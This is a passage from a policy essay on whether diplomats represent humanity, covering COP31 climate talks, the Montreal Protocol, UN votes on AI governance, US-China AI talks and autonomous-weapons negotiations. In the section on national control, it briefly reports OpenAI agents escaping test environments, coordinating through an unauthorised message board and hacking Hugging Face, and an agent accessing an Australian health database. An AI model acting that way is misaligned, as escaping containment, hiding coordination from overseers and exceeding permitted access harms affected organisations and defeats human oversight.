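Chatterjee and Kung estimate that the opposing groups each contained more than a hundred countries. The convention has only 198 parties, so the two counts cannot both be right. Each side had counted whole blocs whose members disagreed. Many developing countries said they would have accepted the pact without the fossil-fuel wording, but the EU would not. Because the pact required consensus, either side could have saved it by giving way.

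Governments made more progress on less prominent business. They agreed on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One decision moved the Adaptation Fund, which pays for projects in poor countries, fully under the Paris Agreement. But governments could not agree on their programme for cutting emissions or on guidance on what national pledges should contain, the two items closest to the convention's purpose.

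### The United States leaves

The United States has joined the Paris Agreement twice and left it twice. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the treaty's members. WRI's *STATEMENT* (2026) reports that earlier that month President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The country will leave the convention on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

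The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the UN climate convention and is the only one to have announced that it is leaving, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. President Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement within weeks of taking office in 2021. After a withdrawal from the convention, a future president could not rejoin Paris as quickly, because only parties to the convention may join the agreement, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate would have to approve the convention again.

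In UN Climate Change's *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026), the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said that the United States had helped create both treaties because they were "entirely in its national interests". He did not accuse the country of failing humanity. The American government and many Americans disagree with him about what those interests are. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went to Antalya to press for renewed cooperation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), but they had no power to negotiate.

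### Has any of it worked?

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report compares national promises with the emissions cuts needed. The table shows UNEP's estimates from around the time of the Paris conference and from the 2026 edition.

| Expected warming by 2100 | Around 2015 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If governments keep their current policies | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C |
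| If governments carry out their pledges in full | 3–3.5°C | 2.6°C |

The earlier figures come from IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large* (2025) for policies and from UNEP for pledges. The later figures come from ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Rogelj estimates warming of 2.1°C if governments also reach their long-term net-zero targets. The world is already about 1.4°C warmer than before industrialisation.

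A fall of more than a degree in projected warming under current policies would prevent enormous suffering, but it would still leave the world far from what the same governments agreed in Paris, which was to stay well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C. UNEP now considers it impossible to avoid passing 1.5°C by a significant margin. The latest pledges, if fully delivered, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reprints UNEP's summary, puts the cut needed at 24 percent to stay below 2°C and 45 percent for the lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C. Together, the national pledges would achieve roughly half the cut needed to stay below 2°C.

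It is hard to say how much of the improvement the talks caused. UNEP credits the commitments that Paris inspired, but it is a UN agency and has reason to think well of a UN agreement. Part of the fall comes from changes in how UNEP calculates. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of one year's improvement to them. Cheaper technology also contributed a great deal. The price of solar power fell by roughly 90 percent in the decade after 2010, and UNEP notes that solar and wind have grown faster since Paris than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Solar became cheap mainly because Germany guaranteed high prices to producers of solar power from 2000 and China then built huge factories, and no COP required either government to do this.

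Yet technology and diplomacy are partly linked. Germany had a Kyoto target to meet, and companies invest more readily in solar panels if they expect most governments to keep restricting coal. Emissions grew by 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If they had kept growing at the old rate, they would have reached about 63 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 58.4 billion. The timing is consistent with some influence from Paris, but the end of China's building boom would have slowed growth anyway.

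The American withdrawal is the closest thing to an experiment on what the talks achieve. ABC News quotes the UNEP report's lead author, Anne Olhoff, as saying that the change in American policy will probably add 0.1°C of warming by 2100. That figure reflects changes to American energy policy, which the government might have made even if it had stayed in the treaty, since each country chooses its own pledge. The talks probably deserve a modest share of the credit, mostly for making governments publish plans and for maintaining the expectation that fossil fuels will decline.

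Cheap solar power lowers the cost of cutting emissions (restraint, in the hundred-state model) until some countries gain by making cuts even if no others do. Their delegates can support these cuts without caring about foreigners. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

### The small islands

The Alliance of Small Island States, founded in 1990, has 39 members that together produce less than 1 percent of the world's emissions, but its influence has been disproportionately large. At the Copenhagen talks, its members campaigned for a limit of 1.5°C while the large powers favoured 2°C. Before the Paris talks, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a "high ambition coalition" that came to include the EU and the United States, and the Paris Agreement included the 1.5°C limit as a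 goal to pursue. Scientists then worked out what that goal required, and many governments adopted net-zero targets for 2050 as a result.

De Brum could serve his country and the world at the same time. Parts of the Marshall Islands lie barely two metres above the sea, and a warming limit that saved them would also protect Bangladesh and Miami. Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares* quotes a warning that for such islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun". A country's interest matches the common interest when the country suffers early or badly from something that harms nearly everyone and would pay little for the remedy. Countries that meet only the first condition behave differently. India, for example, is extremely vulnerable to heat but has a great deal of coal to give up.

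The islands' interests differ from other people's when the remedy is a payment. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed that industrial countries finance an insurance pool for victims of rising seas. Governments agreed to create a fund for loss and damage in 2022, and pledges in its first years came to less than $1 billion. The islands have a strong claim to that money because others caused the harm, but the claim is against rich countries, so not everyone shares an interest in it. The economies of the alliance's members also differ. Guyana, a low-lying mainland member, has become a large oil producer since 2019, and Papua New Guinea exports gas, so it is not surprising that members lobbied on both sides in Antalya.

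Nauru has joined its neighbours in warning the world about rising seas, but it also sponsors a company that wants to mine the seabed. In 2021 it used a treaty clause to give Pardo's International Seabed Authority two years to finish its mining rules. Palau, Fiji and Samoa called for a moratorium. Most island states speak for the planet on climate because their situation gives them the same interest as future generations everywhere, but being small and endangered does not by itself make a government do so.

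Small island states also depend on how the talks are run. Health Policy Watch notes that they rely on universal diplomacy to give them equal weight with major powers. In Dubai, the presidency declared the fossil-fuel text adopted while the islands' negotiators were still outside the room coordinating their position. Their lead speaker, Anne Rasmussen of Samoa, told the conference that it had made the decision without them. Delegates gave her a standing ovation but did not change the text.

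### Why ozone was easier

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows what state delegates can achieve when national interests match humanity's. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol required members to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments banned them. Every country has joined. Countries have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

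The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained $1,373 billion. In Barrett's notation, *b* was much larger than *c*, so the United States had no incentive to free ride. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer later estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Their estimate of climate damage now looks low, but it helps explain why the United States led the Montreal negotiations and abandoned Kyoto.

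The American delegates still had to win the argument at home. In 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. President Reagan, who had had skin cancer, sided with the State Department. Its negotiator, Richard Benedick, went to Montreal with instructions to seek deep cuts in CFCs, so he could serve humanity by following his orders. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to accept international limits, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes.

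The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol gave countries with less to gain from it other reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or import certain products containing CFCs from them, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. That risk grew as more countries joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. China and India joined after the fund was created.

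Climate negotiators have mostly avoided trade measures, since almost every product involves fossil fuels at some stage. The closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's trade restrictions is the EU's charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement and some other goods. Many developing countries attacked it in Antalya as a unilateral measure that shifts costs onto them. The ozone restrictions had an advantage over the EU charge because governments negotiated them together and offered money at the same time.

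### How AI differs

Fewer states matter in AI negotiations than in climate talks. The members of the G20, excluding the African Union, produce 76 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, and even a deal among all of them would leave much to do. Only a handful of countries can build the most advanced AI models, and two are well ahead. Those two governments can arrange an agreement more easily without 196 others holding a veto, but they have less desire for one because concern about relative gains is strongest between two rivals. Other countries would also have less protection. An agreement between the United States and China could resemble the Copenhagen deal, but with no overnight session at which a country like Tuvalu could object.

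The speed of AI mostly makes agreement harder. Kyoto took more than seven years to enter into force, and governments renew their Paris pledges every five years. Developers would release several generations of AI models in that time, so a treaty that named particular capabilities or amounts of computing power would soon be out of date. One advantage of speed is that a minister who agrees to test AI models may see the benefit before the next election, while money spent on cutting emissions today mostly benefits people decades from now.

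Only a few private companies develop the leading AI models, which should make frontier AI easier to restrain than the burning of fuel by billions of people. A government could begin with those companies and the factories that make their chips. Few companies produce advanced chips, so a ban on selling them to countries outside a treaty could work much like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members. But AI companies know more about the technology than the officials who are supposed to regulate them, and governments regard them as national champions. AI companies might profit from selling safer models, but a pause would give them nothing to sell in place of the models it stopped, whereas DuPont could profit from a ban on CFCs because it had a substitute.

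Agreement is much harder when a technology has military value. Coal gives a country little advantage in war, but at Kyoto the American delegation still secured an exemption for fuel used in multilateral military operations. The most capable AI systems may help find targets or break into enemy networks, and defence ministries will have a large say in any delegate's instructions. A government may refuse to share anything about its models with a rival, even if it would split the cost of cleaner power stations with that rival.

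The harm from AI is also less visible. Delegates in Paris had lived through heatwaves and floods, and negotiators in Montreal had recently learned of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The worst predicted harms from AI have not happened, and experts disagree about whether they will, which makes agreement harder for now. A serious accident could change that quickly if it frightened governments without being so bad that agreement came too late. But even visible harm does not always move governments. The typhoon that brought Saño to tears in 2013 did not lead any country to improve its emissions pledge.

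Cheating would be harder to detect in AI than in climate, and this may be the most damaging difference between them. Researchers can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from its fuel trade and check the estimate by satellite. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its demand for electricity, but could not tell from outside whether it was training a forbidden model or running permitted ones. A finished model fits on a few hard drives and emits nothing that a monitoring station could detect.

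## Whom have delegates spoken for in AI negotiations so far?

AI negotiators have had only a few years, compared with 35 for climate negotiators, and have mostly produced resolutions, declarations and speeches, with almost no binding law. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026. Only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Hardly anyone at such a debate opposes using AI for humanity's benefit, so listeners learn little about whom a delegate represents when she says she favours it.

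### Three tests

It is easier to believe that a delegate speaks for humanity if her position passes these tests:

- **Cost:** the position costs her own state something.
- **Reversal:** her state would hold the same position if its place in the AI race were reversed, so that a leader had fallen behind or a straggler had moved ahead.
- **Outsiders:** the position gives weight to people outside her state.

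Suppose a delegate from a country with no AI companies demands that every developer report serious accidents within three days. The demand fails the cost test because her country gives up nothing. It passes the reversal test if her government would still make it with a large AI company at home, though other delegations can only guess whether it would. It passes the outsider test if the reports go to every country the accident might affect, including those outside the treaty.

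If a position fails the cost test, self-interest would explain it equally well, but it can still be good for the world, as the Marshall Islands' demand for a 1.5°C limit was. Passing the test doesn't prove much about motives either, since governments sometimes act against their material interests to gain prestige.

### From consensus to recorded votes

The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, more than 120 countries backed the text, and it passed without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China co-sponsored it. The resolution called for safe and trustworthy AI, respect for human rights and help for poorer countries, but did not cover military uses.

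The US-led resolution demanded little of the United States. Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024) reported that, according to an American official, the text was based on voluntary promises the White House had obtained from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies in July 2023. The rest of the world was endorsing principles that America's largest developers had already accepted. The resolution serves other countries better where it asks governments to close the digital gap between nations, but it commits nobody to a sum of money. In July 2024, China sponsored a companion resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, and the United States supported China's.

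Delegates have since found it harder to agree. The table lists the Assembly's main decisions on AI. The First Committee deals with disarmament and the Second with economic development, and every UN member belongs to both.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on trustworthy AI | no vote | | |
| August 2025 | Creation of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue | no vote | | |
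| November 2025 | Military uses of AI (First Committee) | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| November 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems (First Committee) | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the scientific panel | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance (Second Committee) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The United States led the AI race throughout this period, so its lead cannot explain why it wrote the first of these texts and opposed the last four. Its government did change, when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

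### The vote on the scientific panel

The resolution of August 2025 created the panel to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, according to the UN's press release. It gave the panel the job of summarising research but no power to regulate. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended. Such appointments often go through without a vote, but the American representative asked for one.

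The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records one delegate's objections to the panel and the Global Dialogue. Speaking "with sovereignty in mind", she called them a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century".

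Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Many American allies supported the panel openly. Cyprus welcomed it on behalf of the European Union and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea.

The American position fails the cost test, and the representative's own statement gives reason to doubt that it passes the reversal test. She linked her objection to a competition that her country was winning. If the United States trailed China, it would have good reason to want independent scientists to examine Chinese models.

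Most of the 117 states that voted for the panel also gave up little by doing so, and they gain knowledge they could not easily produce themselves. Secretary-General António Guterres made this part of his case for the panel, saying it would let all states take part on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity" (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). America's allies took a slightly larger risk by voting against Washington's wishes on something it evidently cared about. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked for developing countries to be fairly included in shaping AI's future. That request covers most of the world's people, but it is also what the bloc's members want for themselves.

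Ukraine had joined the EU's statement of welcome but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank. Ukraine may have had other reasons for objecting, but a conflict of interest would matter to everyone who reads the panel's reports. Most delegations judged that excluding one disputed member was not worth losing the other 39.

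### The case for national control

A week later, governments and companies met in New Delhi for the fourth AI summit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told them that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He had made the same argument the previous September at a Security Council debate, recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary, summed up the message as a firm refusal to let the UN dictate American policy.

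A serious argument for this position is that national control serves people better than central rules, including people outside the United States. Voters can remove a national government that regulates AI badly, but not a UN body. By V-Dem's count, three-quarters of the world's people live in autocracies, which would help write any global rule and might well use it to restrict what citizens can ask an AI model.

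A mistake in a central rule also affects every country at once. Suppose regulators have to decide whether a model that diagnoses cancer needs two more years of trials. If each country decides for itself, some will approve the model early, and the others can see how patients there fare. If a single global rule requires the trials and that turns out to be the wrong decision, patients everywhere get the model two years late. Kratsios has also warned that heavy regulation concentrates power over AI, which would make the technology easier for a tyrant to misuse.

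The argument also suits countries that don't lead in AI. Paraguay, which has no AI industry to protect, voted with the United States on both the panel and the Russian draft, though its government is also a close ally of Trump's. Small countries have often had reason to fear rules that larger countries wrote in humanity's name.

National control works less well when the harm crosses a border. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had accessed an Australian government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation noted. Australians can't vote out the government that regulates OpenAI. Kratsios's reasoning is also stronger against a global regulator than against a panel of scientists, which can provide information that American regulators could use too. For example, days before the Australian disclosure, the panel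 described how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

The United States was willing to accept international texts that did not bind it. It and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris summit, but in New Delhi the United States joined China and more than eighty other countries and organisations in endorsing one. The New Delhi declaration's wording about spreading AI's benefits passes the outsider test, but the declaration is voluntary and obliges no one to act on it. Kratsios offered to help poorer countries buy and use American AI, which might benefit them greatly and would also benefit American companies.

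### A summary instead of an agreement

The Global Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, ended in a summary by the co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a text that governments had negotiated. A summary lets countries hear each other without arguing over wording, and it can include views that a consensus text would have to leave out, but it binds nobody. No delegate in Geneva had to accept or refuse a cost, so there is almost nothing in the session to apply the cost test to.

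The Dialogue's universal membership helps outsiders only if they can afford to attend. By November 2026 Zambia was complaining that poorer countries still had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the second session.

The United States and China moved further apart over these months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a background paper prepared for a private dialogue that July (Brookings, 2026).

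### The United States and China at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of the most capable AI systems, including loss of human control. France held the presidency, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. France argued that AI is a matter of international security, and therefore the Council's business, because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking.

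Kratsios spoke for the United States. He accepted that governments should talk, but said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Seven months earlier, the United States had told the UN to focus on its core missions, beginning with peace and security. When France brought AI to the Council as a question of peace and security, the United States still did not want the discussion to lead to rules.

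Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for more international solidarity and equal attention to development and security, according to CRI's *중국 대표 "AI의 더 나은 방향·더 선한 방향으로의 발전 촉구* (2026), a Korean-language report from China's state broadcaster. The Chinese position is sharper in the headline of dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* (2026). China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

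China's best argument for negotiating at the UN is that AI will change lives in nearly two hundred countries, while companies in one of them control most of the strongest models, and only the UN gives all the others a seat. Many African and Asian governments agree for their own reasons. They can also download China's best models for free, while American companies keep theirs closed.

This position passes the outsider test more easily than the American one, but it has problems with the other two. China trails the United States in frontier AI, so international limits would mostly bind its rival. It can also usually count on more votes than the United States in a UN committee. In 2025 it proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI, based in Shanghai, much as Malta once bid to host the seabed agency. Giving models away helps a company that is behind win users, and nobody knows whether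 China would still allow it if its models were the best in the world. China has also been less keen on oversight of its military. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles, but China and the United States declined.

The people who asked the Council for the most specific rules did not represent states. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives their proposals:

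- Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for fast reporting of incidents.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
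- Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to have to share complete records of what their agents did. He thought the greatest danger was the gap in power between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

Altman and Amodei asked for rules that would put some burden on their own companies, so they were speaking partly against their own interests. But common standards would also burden their competitors, and the largest companies could meet them most easily. Delangue's company was the victim of the July attack and earns its money from openly shared models, so both of his recommendations suited it. Still, Altman and Amodei, who head two leading American AI companies, had asked for more international coordination than the American delegate would accept.

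### A channel between two rivals

Xi Jinping, China's president, arrived in Washington on the day of the Council meeting. After he and Trump held three days of talks, their governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

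Biden administration officials had already discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, although Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the summit the two countries' first AI dialogue. Roytburg also noted that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public while his officials discussed them. A president can find it easier to allow such talks when no domestic audience is watching, as the Korean students did when their teammates were out of the room.

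A working incident channel would divide the burden of reporting fairly well between the two powers. A government that reports an accident tells its main rival that its technology has failed, and may reveal something about how that technology works. Both sides would face this burden, so neither would obviously want to drop the arrangement if they swapped places. The channel's worst weakness is its treatment of other countries. Australia and Kenya would have no right to hear about an incident, even one that affected them, and would have to hope that one of the two powers warned them.

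People outside both countries would benefit if the channel stopped an accident from turning into a war, even if neither government cared about them. But the announcement gave few details, and more of the two leaders' published commitments were about coal, tariffs and rare earths. The channel would also be useful only if someone were willing to send bad news through it.

### Fourteen years on autonomous weapons

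An autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target without a person's approval. Diplomats have been discussing limits on such weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Guterres had asked governments to start negotiating a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and in November the convention's members met for a week to decide what to do.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on rules to stop or limit machines that kill without human control. Campaigners said that most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the convention has 128 members and decides by consensus. Russia was holding up the talks on the Friday, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer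 robots'* (2026). By Saturday morning, ABC News reported, delegates had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it would be binding.

Campaigners blamed Russia most, but also the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that others might view it less favorably. Max Tegmark, a physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talking about the issue.

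Under consensus every government has a veto, but it is much more useful to a government that is content with things as they are. This explains the outcome. On a scale where 0 is ending the talks and 10 is negotiating a binding treaty at once, 120 governments might accept anything up to 10 while one accepts nothing above 2. That government would block any text at 3 or higher, and a text at 2 would pass because the other 120 prefer it to 0. Austria could have used its own veto only to end the talks.

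The governments that resisted have arguments in their favor. The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine carries them out. In a 2018 paper for the same talks, the United States argued that autonomous functions could make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Inspectors could not easily check compliance with a ban, because a software update can remove a drone's need for human permission to attack. A country that obeyed the ban might end up fighting one that had signed it but did not comply. And a treaty that the main military powers refused to join would leave most of the weapons in use, which is a reason to keep those powers in the negotiations even if the resulting text is weak.

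These arguments count for less coming from Russia, which is using drones in large numbers in Ukraine and wants to keep improving them. The United States gives weight to foreign civilians when it argues from accuracy, and its argument could be right. But one would expect this argument from the country with the most advanced armed forces, and it better supports setting a standard of accuracy than having no binding rule.

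The states that want a treaty would often give up little under one. Panama has no army, Ireland and Austria are neutral, and New Zealand is far from any likely enemy. Brazil and Belgium would give up more because both have substantial arms industries. A ban would also protect most of these countries from weapons that others can afford and they cannot, which puts them in the position Malta was in over the seabed.

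Governments that would lose more from limits on autonomous weapons are more cautious. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to continue UN discussions on these weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The 15 that abstained included China, India and Israel, but also Ukraine, Poland and the three Baltic states. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and relies on cheap drones to make up the difference. It could lose territory if autonomy were limited, so its abstention does not show that Ukrainians care less about humanity than the Irish do.

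The reversal test usually involves a hypothetical situation, but the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines provides a real case. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all joined it when a Russian attack seemed unlikely. In 2025, three years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, all five announced that they were leaving. They had spoken for landmine victims everywhere while their own security seemed to allow it. Some of the states now calling for a ban on autonomous weapons would probably also reverse their position if a neighbour became dangerous.

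Supporters of a treaty could take it to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text over Russia's objection. Campaigners and friendly governments similarly made the landmine treaty outside the consensus forum, and it greatly reduced the use of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

The General Assembly has already voted on a related question. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes two drafts that the First Committee approved in November 2025, one of them about the danger of putting AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records that the full Assembly then adopted that text by 118 votes to nine, with nuclear-armed states among the nine. Most of the 118 have no nuclear weapons and gave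 up nothing by voting for it. The United States opposed the text although President Biden had agreed with Xi a year earlier that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The change of president may explain this, or the United States may have preferred a promise to one rival over a text that the whole Assembly could interpret.

### The Russian draft

Three days after the weapons conference ended, Russia was asking the UN to do more about AI through a draft resolution in the Second Committee. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI, and addressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

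The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. The Russian newspaper Kommersant gives 42 abstentions in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Kommersant published the result at 7.42 that morning in Moscow, when it was still 24 November in New York. On either count, more states voted no or abstained than voted yes. The draft passed because the Assembly's rules do not count abstentions as votes. The full Assembly will take it up in December.

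Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, presented the vote as a victory for countries that want to build their digital future without taking orders from a few states and corporations. He accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. EconoTimes reports what the others said:

- The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
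- Ireland, for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI, in using it and in setting the rules for it.
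- Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.
- Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

Russia's best argument is that the West rejected a mild and mostly familiar draft because it came from Russia. The draft left out military AI. One of its 13 points, as Kommersant quotes it, was that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution of March 2024 contained almost exactly the same sentence, and no country had asked for a vote on that resolution.

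Opponents can answer that repeating familiar wording in a second text can still do harm. The Assembly had set up a panel and a Dialogue in 2025 after months of careful negotiation. If any group of states can pass a resolution about them by a narrow majority, the next majority can try to steer them, and governments that lose these votes may stop taking part. The United States objected to the content, and a preference for certain technologies could make a rule worse for everyone.

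Russia's position required it to give up little. It asked for UN leadership on the uses of AI in which Russia is weak and left out the military uses that Russia had just protected in Geneva. It is also hard to imagine Russia giving the UN a say over the world's best AI models if they were Russian. The draft did better at representing outsiders, because Cuba's request for a share in making the rules is fair whoever sponsors it. But the draft's promise to protect human rights is hard to take seriously when North Korea has put its name to it.

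The European and Canadian votes are also weak evidence that delegates spoke for humanity. These governments lost nothing by following proper procedure, and they already have influence over the existing process. Australia, Canada and the EU would have been more convincing if they had offered to pay for Zambia's delegates.

Mexico was the most consistent, taking much the same view of the UN's role whether the obstacle was American or Russian. It had regretted the American demand for a vote on the panel in February, had helped to propose the weapons negotiations, and now supported a Russian text while defending the mandates that Russia's critics were worried about. Mexico gives up little by taking this position, since it has no leading AI company, but its consistency does suggest a principle beyond loyalty to a bloc. Zambia was asking for something it needed itself. Dozens of other poor countries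 also needed it, as did any people whose only delegate would otherwise have had to stay at home.

### Governments' choices and delegates' choices

All of these votes and statements are evidence about governments. The American who asked for a vote on the scientific panel had a legal duty to follow the President's instructions. Less than two years earlier, a predecessor at the same mission had urged the Assembly to close the digital gap between nations. If the two had swapped places, each would presumably have given the other's speech, so the speeches don't show that one of them cared about humanity and the other did not.

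Several delegates spoke for blocs, which left even less room for their own views. Cyprus presented the EU's position in February and Ireland did so in November, because each held the EU's rotating presidency at the time. Uruguay's representative read a statement that had to be acceptable to more than 130 governments.

Delegates have more influence over wording. In Geneva, the seven countries wanted to open negotiations and Russia did not, but someone found that both sides would accept the word "elaborate". This is ordinary diplomatic work, done overnight by people with some freedom to propose different wording. The compromise kept the talks going until 2028, which may help humanity or may only have given the objectors two more years. The published record does not show who suggested the word or whether anyone exceeded their instructions to get it accepted.

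It also leaves out what delegates tell their ministries. An American official may have advised against calling the vote on the panel, and a Russian official may have thought the weapons proposal sensible. If so, the evidence is in cables that governments usually keep secret for decades. Governments' public statements can also mislead. Roytburg found that American officials were discussing guardrails that their president said he did not want.

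Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador at the weapons conference, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, then said, "Diplomats are very slow." His government had asked for faster negotiations, so he was following his instructions too, even though he sounded as though he was speaking for himself.

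## Do officials appointed to serve everyone do so?

In Geneva, Frederico Meyer answered to the Brazilian government, whatever he thought humanity needed. Some other officials owe their posts to states but have promised to serve a larger body, such as a world court or a currency union. If they favour their home countries anyway, giving AI delegates a global mandate might change little.

### Judges at the International Court of Justice

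The International Court of Justice has 15 judges, all from different countries. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect them for nine years and can re-elect them. Every judge promises to be impartial, but a judge doesn't have to step aside when her own country is a party to a case. A party with no national on the bench may appoint an ad hoc judge for that case, who makes the same promise. Lord Phillimore, a British jurist who helped design the system in 1920, thought national judges would protect their countries' interests and help their colleagues understand unfamiliar legal systems.

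*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) examined cases from 1946 to 2004 and found that judges sided with the country that had appointed them, or their home country, about 90 percent of the time. *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) repeated the analysis for 18 cases decided between 2005 and 2016. The applicant in the table is the country that brought the case.

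| | Voted for the applicant | Voted for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| That party's own judge | 15 of 17 | 16 of 18 |
| Judges with no link to either party | 119 of 235 | 116 of 235 |

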